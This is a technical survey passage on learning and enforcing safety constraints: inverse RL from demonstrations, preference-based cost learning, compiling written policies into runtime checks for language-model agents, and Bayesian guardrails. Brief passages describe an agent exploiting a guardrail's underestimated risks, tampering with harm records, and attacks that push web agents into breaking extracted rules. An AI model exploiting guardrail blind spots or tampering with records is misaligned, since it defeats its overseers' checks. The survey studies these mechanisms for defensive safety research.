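Lindner and colleagues prove that the alternative of recovering a reward that explains each expert's behaviour can fail, because the reward may not include the constraint. An example with only two actions shows why.

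A machine can run fast or slow at every step. Running fast gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while running slow gives neither. With γ = 0.9, a machine that always runs fast has a total discounted cost of 10. If the budget is 5, an optimal expert can run the machine fast with probability one half at each step.

Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward under which this behaviour is optimal without constraints. A random choice between two actions is optimal only if both are equally good, so the recovered reward must be the same for fast and slow. But then always running fast is also optimal, even though it uses twice the budget.

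Even when the true rewards are known, the approach fails if the learner tries to express the constraint as one penalty shared by all experts. Suppose a second expert earns 2 for running fast under the same budget and also runs fast half the time. A penalty of 1 makes the first expert indifferent between the actions, but the second expert needs a penalty of 2 to be indifferent.

Recovered rewards also transfer badly. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a reward inferred without restrictions on its form does not generalise to arbitrary constraints and small changes in the dynamics. Restricting the form can solve this, but the designer must then know a suitable restriction.

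### How many experts and how many runs

The hull is safe even after one demonstration, but it may be too small to be useful. Lindner and colleagues measure this by the *regret* of a new task, the reward the controller loses by staying in the hull instead of using the whole safe set. They prove that the regret tends to zero as demonstrations accumulate if the experts are optimal and their rewards come from the same distribution as those of future tasks.

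When rewards are also weighted sums of the features and the problem is finite, the safe set has finitely many corners, and one of them is optimal for any given task. Leaving ties aside, each expert reveals the corner that is optimal for their task, and a new task has no regret if some expert has already revealed its optimal corner. If a particular corner is optimal for a fraction p of tasks, the chance that k experts all miss it and it is optimal for the next task is p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is at most 1/(ek), where e ≈ 2.718. For a safe set with M corners, the chance of any regret on the next task is therefore at most M/(ek). With 20 corners and 200 experts, this is less than 4 per cent.

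However, the number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so twenty features give more than a million.

Lindner and colleagues extend the result to experts who are safe but only near-optimal. However, their proof treats a probability density as a probability. When policies vary continuously, a noisy expert may have zero probability of matching a corner exactly, so the hull can get ever closer to the corner without reaching it. The regret may still shrink towards zero, but it may not reach zero after finitely many demonstrations.

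In practice, the learner also has to estimate each expert's feature expectations from a limited number of runs. If the weights φⱼ have length at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ no certified policy exceeds any budget by more than ε, provided that the learner sees at least

d · ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

runs of each expert. Lindner and colleagues derive their bound from McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, but the printed proof drops a square and can ask for too few runs. The formula above restores it.

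For two features, three constraints, ten experts, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,560 runs per expert. The formula contains n, the number of constraints, which the learner is not supposed to need. But n appears only inside a logarithm, so a designer can safely guess high. Allowing for 300 constraints instead of three raises the figure to about 4,400.

### Gridworlds, driving and new vehicles

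Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in gridworlds and in a driving simulation with several constraints. The learned constraints led to safe driving, even when transferred to different tasks and environments. The alternatives based on inverse reinforcement learning often performed poorly and produced unsafe policies, as the two-action example would suggest. A simulation with known constraints is a fair test of the algorithm, but it doesn't test whether a designer would choose the right features for a real road.

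The choice of features also determines whether a constraint can be applied to another vehicle. The proof that mixtures are safe uses only feature expectations, so it still holds when the dynamics change, as long as the costs depend on the features in the same way. For the car in front of the wall, one feature could be 1 whenever d ≤ 0. Safe experts score zero on this feature, so every certified policy must too, whatever brakes the new car has.

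If every combination of distance and speed has its own feature, the hull again forbids (2,3) even to a car that could stop in time, because experts with weak brakes never visit that state. Qadri and colleagues observe that arguments for transferring learned rewards often assume higher-level features that do not depend on the dynamics, and CoCoRL needs the same assumption. The designer also needs a model, a simulator or trial runs of the new car to determine its feature expectations.

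### Average costs and missing features

The guarantee limits the expected total cost, not the cost of each run. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred counts as safe (ignoring the discount). Liu and colleagues call such a limit a *soft* constraint, because a policy may enter very costly states as long as it does so rarely. If the cost is never negative and the budget is zero, the constraint is *hard*, because the average can be zero only if the cost is zero in practically every run.

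The certificate also doesn't guarantee safety if the features fail to capture the danger. Suppose one feature records whether a car is driving fast and another records whether it is on ice. An expert spends half the time on ice, and drives fast whenever the road is dry but never on ice. A reckless driver on the same road drives fast on the ice and slowly elsewhere. Both score one half on each feature (as shares of discounted time), so CoCoRL cannot tell them apart. To separate them, someone has to think of adding a feature for driving fast on ice, on which the expert scores 0 and the reckless driver one half.

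Unsafe demonstrations do more limited damage. A certified policy's cost is an average of the experts' costs, so it can exceed a budget by no more than the worst expert does. In the example with two demonstrations, suppose the hidden rule is f₁ ≤ 0.5, which the expert at (0.6, 0.2) breaks. The equal mixture is still safe, but a mixture becomes unsafe if it gives this expert a weight above three quarters.

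A new task may also require something no expert did. If every expert drove to the north exit and "reached the south exit" is a feature, every expert and every mixture of them scores zero on it, so no certified controller can reach the south exit, even if the road there is safe. In a new environment, there may be no policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull. The designer then has to collect new demonstrations or justify a stronger assumption about the costs.

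## Learning constraints from human judgements and written policies

People can often tell which of two drives was safer, even if they could not have driven either car or stated the rule behind their choice. A learner can infer a constraint from these judgements when no expert can demonstrate the task. In other cases the rule is already written down, but only as a sentence in a handbook or operating policy, and someone has to turn it into a check a program can run.

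### Fitting a cost to comparisons

The usual model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Every run τ has a total cost C(τ), and a judge picks τ₁ as the safer of two runs with probability

P(τ₁ is safer than τ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(C(τ₁) − C(τ₂))).

If the costs are 1 and 3, this gives 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. A learner works backwards from the judgements to the costs. If 88 out of 100 judges pick the first run, the best-fitting difference in cost is ln(88/12), or about 2. With many runs, a neural network assigns a cost to each step, and the cost of a run is the sum over its steps. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible.

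The formula contains only the difference between the two costs. Adding 10 to both raises them from 1 and 3 to 11 and 13, and the probability is still 0.88. If the limit is 5, both runs are safe under the first pair of costs and unsafe under the second, yet the judge's answers would be the same. More comparisons don't help, because the learner can add 10 to the cost of every run without changing any of the probabilities. Comparisons alone therefore cannot set the threshold between safe and unsafe, since a judge who prefers one run may only be picking the milder of two crashes.

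Labels of single runs can set it. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, treat the label "safe" as a comparison with an imaginary run that lies exactly on the limit. They give this run a cost of 0, so that

P(τ is safe) = 1 / (1 + e^C(τ)).

Suppose a judge labels the first run safe and the second unsafe. If the difference between their costs stays at 2, the best fit subtracts 2 from both, which gives −1 and 1. Any shift between 1 and 3 would also put the runs on the correct sides, so locating the limit precisely requires more labels near it.

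A designer can also set the threshold by assumption. The designer only needs to know one barely acceptable run, or the share of recorded runs that are unsafe. RLSF, a method for learning from safety feedback that Reddy Chirra and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that each step has a cost of 0 or 1 and that the budget is known.

The learned constraint also depends on what the judges are asked. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for training language models, collects separate judgements of an answer's helpfulness and harmlessness, then learns a reward from the first and a cost from the second. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that ordinary preferences mix several unknown aims. If judges are asked only which drive is "better", they may choose a fast and slightly dangerous one, and its low fitted cost would then partly reflect its speed.

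### When a correct ranking is not enough

A constrained controller normally has to keep its average cost within a budget, so the sizes of the costs matter as well as their order. Suppose the budget is 20, nine runs out of ten cost 10, and the tenth costs 200. The average is 29, which is over budget. Now suppose a learned cost function with a limit of 0 assigns −1 to each of the nine safe runs and 3 to the unsafe one. It ranks and labels every run correctly, but the average learned cost is −0.6, so the learner would accept this controller.

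Li and colleagues argue that this happens often, because one failure tends to lead to others and a few runs have very high costs. Their method, PbCRL, adds a "dead zone" of width δ above the limit, so that training pushes the cost of an unsafe run above δ instead of above 0. For an unsafe run whose current cost is 0, a dead zone of width 1 raises the strength of this push from 0.50 to 0.73.

They prove that the dead zone gives unsafe runs higher costs at every step of training than the ordinary loss would. The proof treats each run's cost as a separate number and leaves out the comparisons, although in practice one network has to fit both the costs and the comparisons. It also doesn't show that the average becomes correct. In the example above, the learner would reject the controller only if the unsafe run's learned cost were more than 9.

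PbCRL learns in two stages:

1. It trains the cost network on 18,000 queries about recorded runs. An extra term in the loss rewards variation among the costs, since a nearly flat cost tells the controller little about which actions to avoid.
2. It trains the controller with PPO-Lag, a standard method that raises the penalty for cost whenever the average exceeds the limit. Another 2,000 queries about the controller's own runs correct the cost network during this stage.

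In the second stage, PbCRL also adjusts δ by comparing the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe with the share labelled unsafe. (The printed update takes a gradient with respect to δ, but the predicted share depends on δ only through later training of the network, so the formula cannot describe the whole procedure.)

### Results on simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on six robot tasks. Three robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other three tasks a robot had to reach a goal, push an object or press a button without hitting obstacles. They compared it with RLSF, with PPO-BT, which uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry cost, and with PPO-Lag trained on the true cost. The table shows the average true cost per episode:

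| Task | Limit | True cost known | PbCRL | RLSF | PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 4.66 | 3.26 | 5.58 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.62 | 3.66 | 4.91 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 4.85 | 4.05 | 5.89 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 18.50 | 8.20 | 26.97 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 34.86 | 20.05 | 41.85 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 37.51 | 4.26 | 50.78 |

PbCRL's average was below the limit on every task, while PPO-BT exceeded it on five. RLSF was the most conservative but performed poorly. On the button task its reward was −2.01, compared with 8.73 for PbCRL. Classification accuracy was a poor guide to safety on the same task. PPO-BT's cost model classified 82 per cent of runs correctly and PbCRL's 80, yet PPO-BT exceeded the limit by more than a quarter.

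These are averages, and Li and colleagues do not report the share of runs that exceed the limit. When they set the limit to 20 on all six tasks, PbCRL's average slightly exceeded it on two of them, at 20.25 and 20.66.

The width of the dead zone also affects the average cost, which on the goal task was 28.05 without a dead zone, 18.50 with δ = 1 and 16.49 with δ = 2. Li and colleagues could tell that δ = 1 was a good value because they knew the true costs. A designer with only human judgements would have to rely on the second stage of training. That stage does help, since the average cost on this task was 22.70 without it.

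In the robot experiments, the simulator generated the preference labels from the true costs, and the recorded runs came from a PPO-Lag agent. When Li and colleagues made 30 per cent of the labels wrong, PbCRL's costs on the goal task were no closer to the true distribution than PPO-BT's. Only a small test on a language model used human judgements. Another language model judged the results of that test, and preferred PbCRL's answers for harmlessness in 82.1 per cent of cases, compared with 76.5 per cent for Safe RLHF's.

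### From one sentence to a checkable rule

Written policies pose a different problem, because they often state the threshold but may use vague terms. Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are language models that act through software tools. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes an assistant that operates a car's windows, climate control and navigation. One rule requires the assistant to "automatically close all windows if they are open more than 20%" when it switches on the air conditioning.

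The first task is to name the events. One of the assistant's tools switches on the air conditioning, a second reports the window positions, and a third moves a window. Without the second tool, nobody could check the rule in this form.

The rule is ambiguous. Suppose the four windows are open by 25, 100, 0 and 10 per cent. If the rule applies to each window separately, the assistant must close the first two. If any window above 20 per cent triggers closing them all, it must also close the fourth. If the rule applies only when every window is above 20 per cent, it need not close any. Bouchekir and colleagues' compiler, which uses a language model, applies the first reading.

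The compiler then translates the sentence into a fixed form with five parts: which tool to read, which values to look at, how to compare them, the threshold, and what to do about each value that fails. Here the result is "read the positions; every window; greater than; 20; close that window". Ordinary code can evaluate this without calling a language model again.

Testing the rule on particular cases can reveal mistakes. The first three rows below follow Bouchekir and colleagues' examples, and the other two are further cases worth trying:

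| Windows open (%) | Assistant proposes | The printed rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 100, 0, 10 | air conditioning on | close the first two |
| 25, 100, 0, 10 | air conditioning on, close the first two | nothing |
| 25, 100, 0, 10 | air conditioning on, open all to 50 | close all four |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | air conditioning on | nothing |
| 25, 100, 0, 10 | air conditioning off | close the first two |

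The third case works because the program checks the state that the proposed actions would produce, much as a shield does. The last case looks like a mistake. The printed rule's trigger is the air-conditioning tool, whatever the setting, so switching the air conditioning off would close the windows too. (The working program may check the setting elsewhere.)

In a test over a longer conversation, the printed rule stays active once the assistant has used the tool. If all the windows were closed at that point and the driver later asks to open one halfway, the rule would require the assistant to close it again. But another rule in the same policy allows opening the window if the driver confirms. Someone has to decide whether the first rule applies only when the air conditioning comes on or for as long as it runs.

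Other systems check for such misreadings in a separate step. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a language model only fills in a form for each sentence, and a fixed compiler builds the rules. A language model then translates each rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence. A person reviews only the rules that this or other checks flag, so a misreading that no check catches may still get through.

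### Enforcing the rule on an agent

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives every rule three parts: a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. AgentSpec intercepts each action before it happens and evaluates the rules that apply. It can stop the agent, ask a person, carry out a prepared action or tell the language model to reconsider. The example rule is short, but its effect depends mostly on the code that decides who counts as family.

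Some requirements can't be checked by looking at a single action. *PolicyGuard* (2026) finds that a substantial share of company policy concerns procedure, for example whether the agent offered insurance and the customer answered. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) therefore compiles each policy into a graph of the whole procedure and uses it to guide the agent to the next required step. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) records which earlier events may have influenced an action. Its rules can then block an email to an outsider that depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, but allow one that depends on neither.

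*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extracts rules in linear temporal logic from policy documents. A language model rewrites vague rules, splits compound ones and merges duplicates. Since some extracted rules may be wrong, ShieldAgent gives each a learned weight and may allow an action that breaks a rule if the weighted total is favourable. This reduces false alarms but gives up the strict guarantee of a classical shield.

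Systems also differ in what they do when a check breaks. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) blocks the action. The system by Bouchekir and colleagues ignores the broken check so that it cannot block a correct action. Their printed algorithm also releases the assistant's last revision without checking it again.

### How accurate is the translation?

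The easiest measure is whether the translated rules compile, meaning they are well-formed code. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent translated 607 policies into rules, all of which compiled within two attempts. But a rule that compiles can still misstate its policy, for example by closing the windows at 80 per cent instead of 20.

In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) also tested what the rules do. Of the access policies that their program accepted for translation, 95.3 per cent compiled. The rules passed 98.9 per cent of the negative tests, which presumably contain requests that the policy should refuse, but only 82.2 per cent of the positive ones. A rule that refused everything would pass every negative test. The program also generated the tests, so a misreading of the policy could affect the rule and its test in the same way.

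Mondl and colleagues automatically translated a policy of 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. Their translation covered more of the rules than Hong and colleagues, who had earlier written checks for 23 of them by hand. However, the policy language it used cannot yet express the order of actions.

Wang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because the same program enforced both hand-written rules and rules written by OpenAI's o1 model:

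| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | flagged 333 of 364 risky programs (91%) | stopped 87.26% of risky cases |
| Household robot | prevented every hazardous task | stopped 95.56% of risky cases |
| Self-driving car | prevented all 8 violations | prevented 5 of 8 |

The 364 programs exclude two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the relevant flaw. The two columns use different test sets, so the gap between them only roughly measures what the translation loses.

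Some of the generated rules were too narrow, and others were too broad. Given examples of important configuration files, o1 wrote a rule that protected those files but not similar ones. Given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, it banned all pouring, including watering a plant. A rule for driving in fog or rain limited the speed only in the fast lane. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) likewise warns that ambiguous wording may lead to incomplete or incorrect rules.

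Wang and colleagues call the robot's figure of 95.56 per cent "precision", but their table defines it as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is normally called recall. They report 70.96 per cent as recall and link it to the safe versions of the tasks, so it is unclear what this figure measures.

### How accurate is the enforcement?

On Chen and colleagues' own benchmark of web tasks, ShieldAgent classified 90.4 per cent of runs correctly under one type of attack, with false alarms in 5.6 per cent of cases, and 91.7 per cent under another, with false alarms in 4.0 per cent. These figures provide little evidence of how well it translates written policies into rules, because the attacks were designed to make the agent break rules that had already been extracted. The test would probably not cover a clause missed during extraction.

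Working alongside an agent was harder for ShieldAgent. On tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, it raised the share of successful runs that followed the policy from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent, so about half of the successful runs still broke a rule.

Strict rules can also make an agent useless. With Wang and colleagues' hand-written rules, the household robot completed 54.26 per cent of the safe tasks, only slightly less than the 58.62 per cent it completed without them. Mondl and colleagues' rules blocked between 94 and 100 per cent of the ordinary runs in which the medical agent tried to change a record. They present these high block rates as a sign of broad coverage, but a rule against all changes would block 100 per cent. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation first. The agent had no chance to comply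 because Mondl and colleagues replayed old recordings.

Bouchekir and colleagues measured completed tasks instead. Their assistant succeeded in all three attempts on 16 of 30 tasks, compared with 15 for the organisers' baseline. It took 19.2 seconds per turn, while the baseline took 3.2. It did worst when it had to decide whether a request was ambiguous. Code can check that the assistant asked a question, but not whether it should have asked. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) similarly concludes that, for agents in general, simple rules can enforce many of the requirements that benchmarks state, but some still depend on a model's judgement.

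### Hazards that nobody noticed or foresaw

If two recordings look the same but one car's brakes were overheating, the judges will split evenly and the fitted difference in cost will be zero. Rare hazards may not appear in the recordings at all. With 2,000 comparisons, judges see at most 4,000 runs. If a hazard occurs in one run in 10,000, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of 4,000 randomly chosen runs contains it.

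A policy has the same limitation if its author did not think of the hazard. Bouchekir and colleagues note that their checks flag nothing when no compiled rule covers the task. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover an unsafe action that the policy allows.

A designer can instead refuse every action that no rule explicitly allows. This stops some unforeseen actions, but not permitted actions with unknown dangers. It also blocks harmless actions that the rules' author never considered. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may respond to overly strict rules by switching the protection off.

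## Choosing actions under several candidate requirements

Demonstrations, judgements and written policies are often consistent with several possible requirements. The controller may have to act before anyone can say which is right.

### Allowing only what every candidate allows

The most cautious rule permits an action only if every candidate requirement permits it. If the true requirement is among the candidates, the controller cannot break it. In the ten-cell grid with two forbidden cells, for example, three maps fitted the demonstrations, with only cell 3, only cell 4, or both forbidden. A robot that avoids both cells is safe under all three maps and can still cross along the top row.

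But the rule can also leave the controller with no action at all. Suppose a delivery robot must leave a junction by one of three exits, and three candidates remain:

| Candidate | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| B | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| C | allowed | forbidden | allowed |

Any two of the three candidates allow a common exit, but no exit satisfies all three. If the candidates are equally likely, each exit has a one in three chance of being forbidden.

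The robot can run out of safe plans before it reaches the junction. Suppose there are only two exits, one candidate forbids the left one, the other forbids the right one, and the robot cannot stop in the corridor that leads there. The corridor is safe under each candidate alone, because the robot can use the exit that candidate allows, but no single plan is safe under both. The designer therefore has to combine the failure sets of all the candidates and run the backward computation on the result. The corridor then belongs to the backward reachable tube, although it belongs to neither candidate's own tube.

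Chou and colleagues applied the worst-case rule to constraints inferred from demonstrations. Their earlier planner kept every trajectory inside G, the set of states certified as safe under every parameter value θ that fits the demonstrations. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) explains that this often fails because G can be tiny, or consist of separate pieces with no safe path between them. A robot arm in a cluttered home, for example, would need demonstrations that reveal every obstacle before the planner could guarantee that any trajectory is safe.

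### Plans that change as evidence arrives

Their new method allows some risk and reduces it as the robot learns more:

1. Find every θ under which the demonstrations are locally optimal. If the forbidden region is a union of boxes, the program finds the largest box of suitable θ values, removes it from the search and repeats until nothing is left. Chou and colleagues prove that this ends after finitely many rounds and misses no consistent value.
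2. Start from a prior over θ, set the probability of every inconsistent value to zero and rescale the rest.
3. Find the cheapest plan that is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, the safest plan available, or a plan with a good ratio of cost to safety.
4. Follow the plan, update the probabilities with whatever the sensors detect, and plan again if necessary.

For example, suppose the top of an obstacle is equally likely to be at any height between 2 and 4 metres, and the ceiling is at 3.8 metres. No route over the obstacle satisfies the worst-case rule. A drone that flies just below the ceiling has a 90 per cent chance of clearing the obstacle, and it can fly lower if its sensors then show that the top is at 2.5 metres.

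Chou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor in a maze. Five demonstrations revealed five obstacles but little about their size. The quadrotor could sense obstacles up to two metres away, and its planner avoided states from which a collision would be inevitable in a simplified model of its motion. This let the quadrotor enter an area that might be unsafe and still turn back. The new method's average cost over constraints drawn from the consistent set was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for the planner that stayed inside G and 5.51 for an optimistic planner that explored a likely dead end.

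Without such a sensor, the robot may learn about a constraint only by breaking it. In another test, the quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight around uncertain obstacles and could detect only bumps and excessive motor commands. It broke an average of 0.54 constraints per run, compared with 1.30 for a planner that enforced as many sampled constraints as it could and 9.10 for an optimistic planner. Learning by breaking constraints may be acceptable when the result is a light bump, but not when the robot wouldn't survive the hazard.

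The list of candidates can also be wrong. A robot arm reaching around a shelf hit a box that nobody had modelled. The program detected the mistake only after the collision, because no single box-shaped obstacle could explain both the collision and the earlier demonstrations. It then allowed for two obstacles and found a new route.

The quadrotor tests drew the true constraints from the same uniform distribution that the planner assumed, so they don't show how well the method works with a poor prior.

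### A floor under the true theory's probability

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what a controller can guarantee when it has only a probability for each candidate. Each candidate is a *theory*, which is a complete hypothesis about how the observations arise and also gives the probability that an action will cause harm. A theory's posterior is its probability given the observations so far. A guardrail checks each proposed action, as a shield does, and rejects it if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

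This method does not require anyone to write down a safety constraint. The theories can include different interpretations of what counts as harm, and the data make some more probable than others. But the data must contain information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a process that produces such data to future work.

One theorem assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution, in which case the posterior of the true theory tends to 1. After enough observations, the guardrail can pick the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, and the true probability of harm will be no higher than that theory's prediction. However, the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. It also doesn't cover an agent that learns as it acts, because the agent's earlier experience affects what it does next, so its observations aren't independent.

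The main result drops the independence assumption. If the true theory has prior probability p, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δp. With p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.005.

The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. With a prior of 0.1, W starts at 10. Suppose a coin is fair under the true theory, while under its only rival, with prior 0.9, heads has probability 0.9. Heads would lower the true theory's posterior to 0.058 and raise W to 17.2. Tails would raise the posterior to 0.357 and lower W to 2.8. Because the coin is fair, the average of these two values is still 10. In general, the expected value of W never rises. By Ville's inequality (1939), a positive quantity of this kind has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. For W this means reaching 200, which happens when the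 posterior falls to 0.005.

The 5 per cent chance of failure covers the whole run, however long it lasts, and does not apply afresh at every step.

### From the floor to a bound on harm

If the true theory's posterior stays above the floor, the guardrail can ignore theories with posteriors far below it. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior and shortlist each theory whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those ranked above it. If α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is on the shortlist at every step. When it is, the true probability of harm from any action the agent might propose is no higher than the highest probability predicted by a theory on the shortlist.

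Here is an example with five theories and one proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | On the shortlist if α = 0.004 | On the shortlist if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.001 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.01 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.30 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.90 | no | no |

With α = 0.004, just under the floor of 0.005, the bound is 30 per cent, so a guardrail with a threshold of 5 per cent would block the action. If the guardrail used the posterior-weighted average prediction instead, it would estimate the risk at 0.7 per cent and allow the action. Raising α to 0.05 lowers the highest prediction to 2 per cent, but the theorem no longer applies.

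Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that needs no shortlist. It is the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, divided by the floor, which gives 0.0027/0.005 = 0.54 in the example. The bound can exceed 1, and then it provides no information.

Each bound covers only one action, so small risks can add up. If every action has a 10 per cent chance of ending the run in disaster, the chance of disaster within 25 actions is about 93 per cent.

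If the data contain only records of harm, no amount of data can separate the theory "this signal means that harm occurred" from the theory "this signal means that somebody recorded harm", because both predict the same observations as long as the recording works. With a small enough α, however, both theories are likely to stay on the shortlist until the recording first fails. The guardrail can therefore block the first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

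### Ten slot machines that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a simulated agent that repeatedly chooses one of ten slot machines. Each machine has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. All 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so an agent seeking high rewards is drawn towards the dangerous machines. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

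The shortlist guardrail rarely rejected a machine when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. Lowering α to near 0 made the guardrail reject almost every machine, so the agent seldom died but earned little. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. Even a guardrail given the true list allowed many deaths at a threshold of 10 per cent, because the small risks added up.

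The theorem applies only at the cautious end of this range. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires α below about 0.00005. At larger values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous machines. When a machine had a 50 per cent chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that risk.

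### Three assumptions behind the bound

The true theory must be among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what can happen otherwise with a fair coin and two candidate theories, one in which the coin is biased towards heads and one in which it is equally biased towards tails. If the bias is 70 per cent, the first theory is about 4,800 times as probable as the second once there have been ten more heads than tails. A fair coin will repeatedly produce such an excess in both directions, so the guardrail will be almost certain of one wrong theory at some times and of the other at others. If both theories underestimate the harm, so does the bound, whatever the value of α.

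The true theory also needs a reasonably high prior. With a million equally likely candidates and δ = 0.05, the floor is 0.00000005, and the shortlist may include almost every theory that the data don't flatly contradict. The guardrail then behaves much like the worst-case rule. A preference for simple theories, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends, can lower the floor further if the true theory is complicated. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, 20 extra bits lower the floor by a factor of about a million. The designer also has to choose α without knowing which theory is true, and so must guess a lower limit for the true theory's prior.

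Finally, choosing actions this way requires computing the posterior. The slot-machine example has only 1,024 theories, so a program can go through them all. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which applies Bayesian inference to unknown rewards, also assumes that computing an approximate posterior is feasible. For larger problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior, but they list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem. An agent might learn to propose the actions whose risk the network underestimates. Finding the shortlist is also much harder than estimating the posterior.

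A July 2026 follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), changes the guarantee so that danger is measured by the ideal posterior, not by what is actually true. A trained predictor estimates how much an answer would raise the risk of harm compared with giving no answer, and a guardrail withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a predictor whose answers are dangerous by this measure despite the guardrail. The theorem therefore doesn't need the truth to be among the candidates, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or protect against a hazard that the posterior misses.

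### What caution costs

Caution is easiest to justify when the written requirement says nothing about a situation. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. She tests it on a map without lava, and the robot later meets lava. Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that

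P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training map),

where a larger β means a more competent designer. The training map has no lava, so every possible value for lava leads to the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the written reward, even if the designer happened to give it a value of zero.

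Suppose each move costs 1, a direct route takes four moves and crosses one unfamiliar patch, and a detour takes eight moves. The patch may be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability:

| Route | Patch worth −10 | Patch worth 0 | Patch worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the direct route, because averaging discards the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample rewards from the posterior and plan for the worst one, which leads to the detour. In their simulations, 5 per cent of the test map was lava, and a robot that planned this way entered the lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had only raw measurements and no lava sensor. It did worse when a classifier had sorted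 the terrain into the three familiar types. The written reward was then no longer a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements, which made it harder to infer the possible true rewards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same robot would also avoid a pot of gold. In the table, the detour wastes 14 points if the patch is worth +10.

Comparing worst cases across candidate rewards also requires a common reference point. Adding 100 to every route's reward under one candidate doesn't change how the routes rank under that candidate, but it can change which candidate gives the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average behaviour on the training map worked best. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

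A controller can also be cautious by minimising its largest regret. Its regret under a candidate is the reward it loses compared with the best plan for that candidate. In the example, the detour's largest regret is 14 and the direct route's is 6, so the controller takes the direct route. If the patch might instead be worth −100, the direct route's largest regret would be 96 and the controller would take the detour. In simulations with randomly generated problems, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found that policies chosen by this rule had far lower true regret than worst-case policies. But for a safety requirement, the rule's choice of plan depends on how many points someone assigns to a violation.

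Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give the agent a safe mentor to limit what it loses through caution. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent assigns some probability to rewards as low as −L. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, the mentor takes over. With L = 100, for example, a 2 per cent chance of receiving −100 for ever would trigger this even if the agent otherwise expected the maximum reward, because 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02. The mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from it. The chance of this at each step falls from 10 per cent at step 1,000 to 1 per cent at step 1,000,000.

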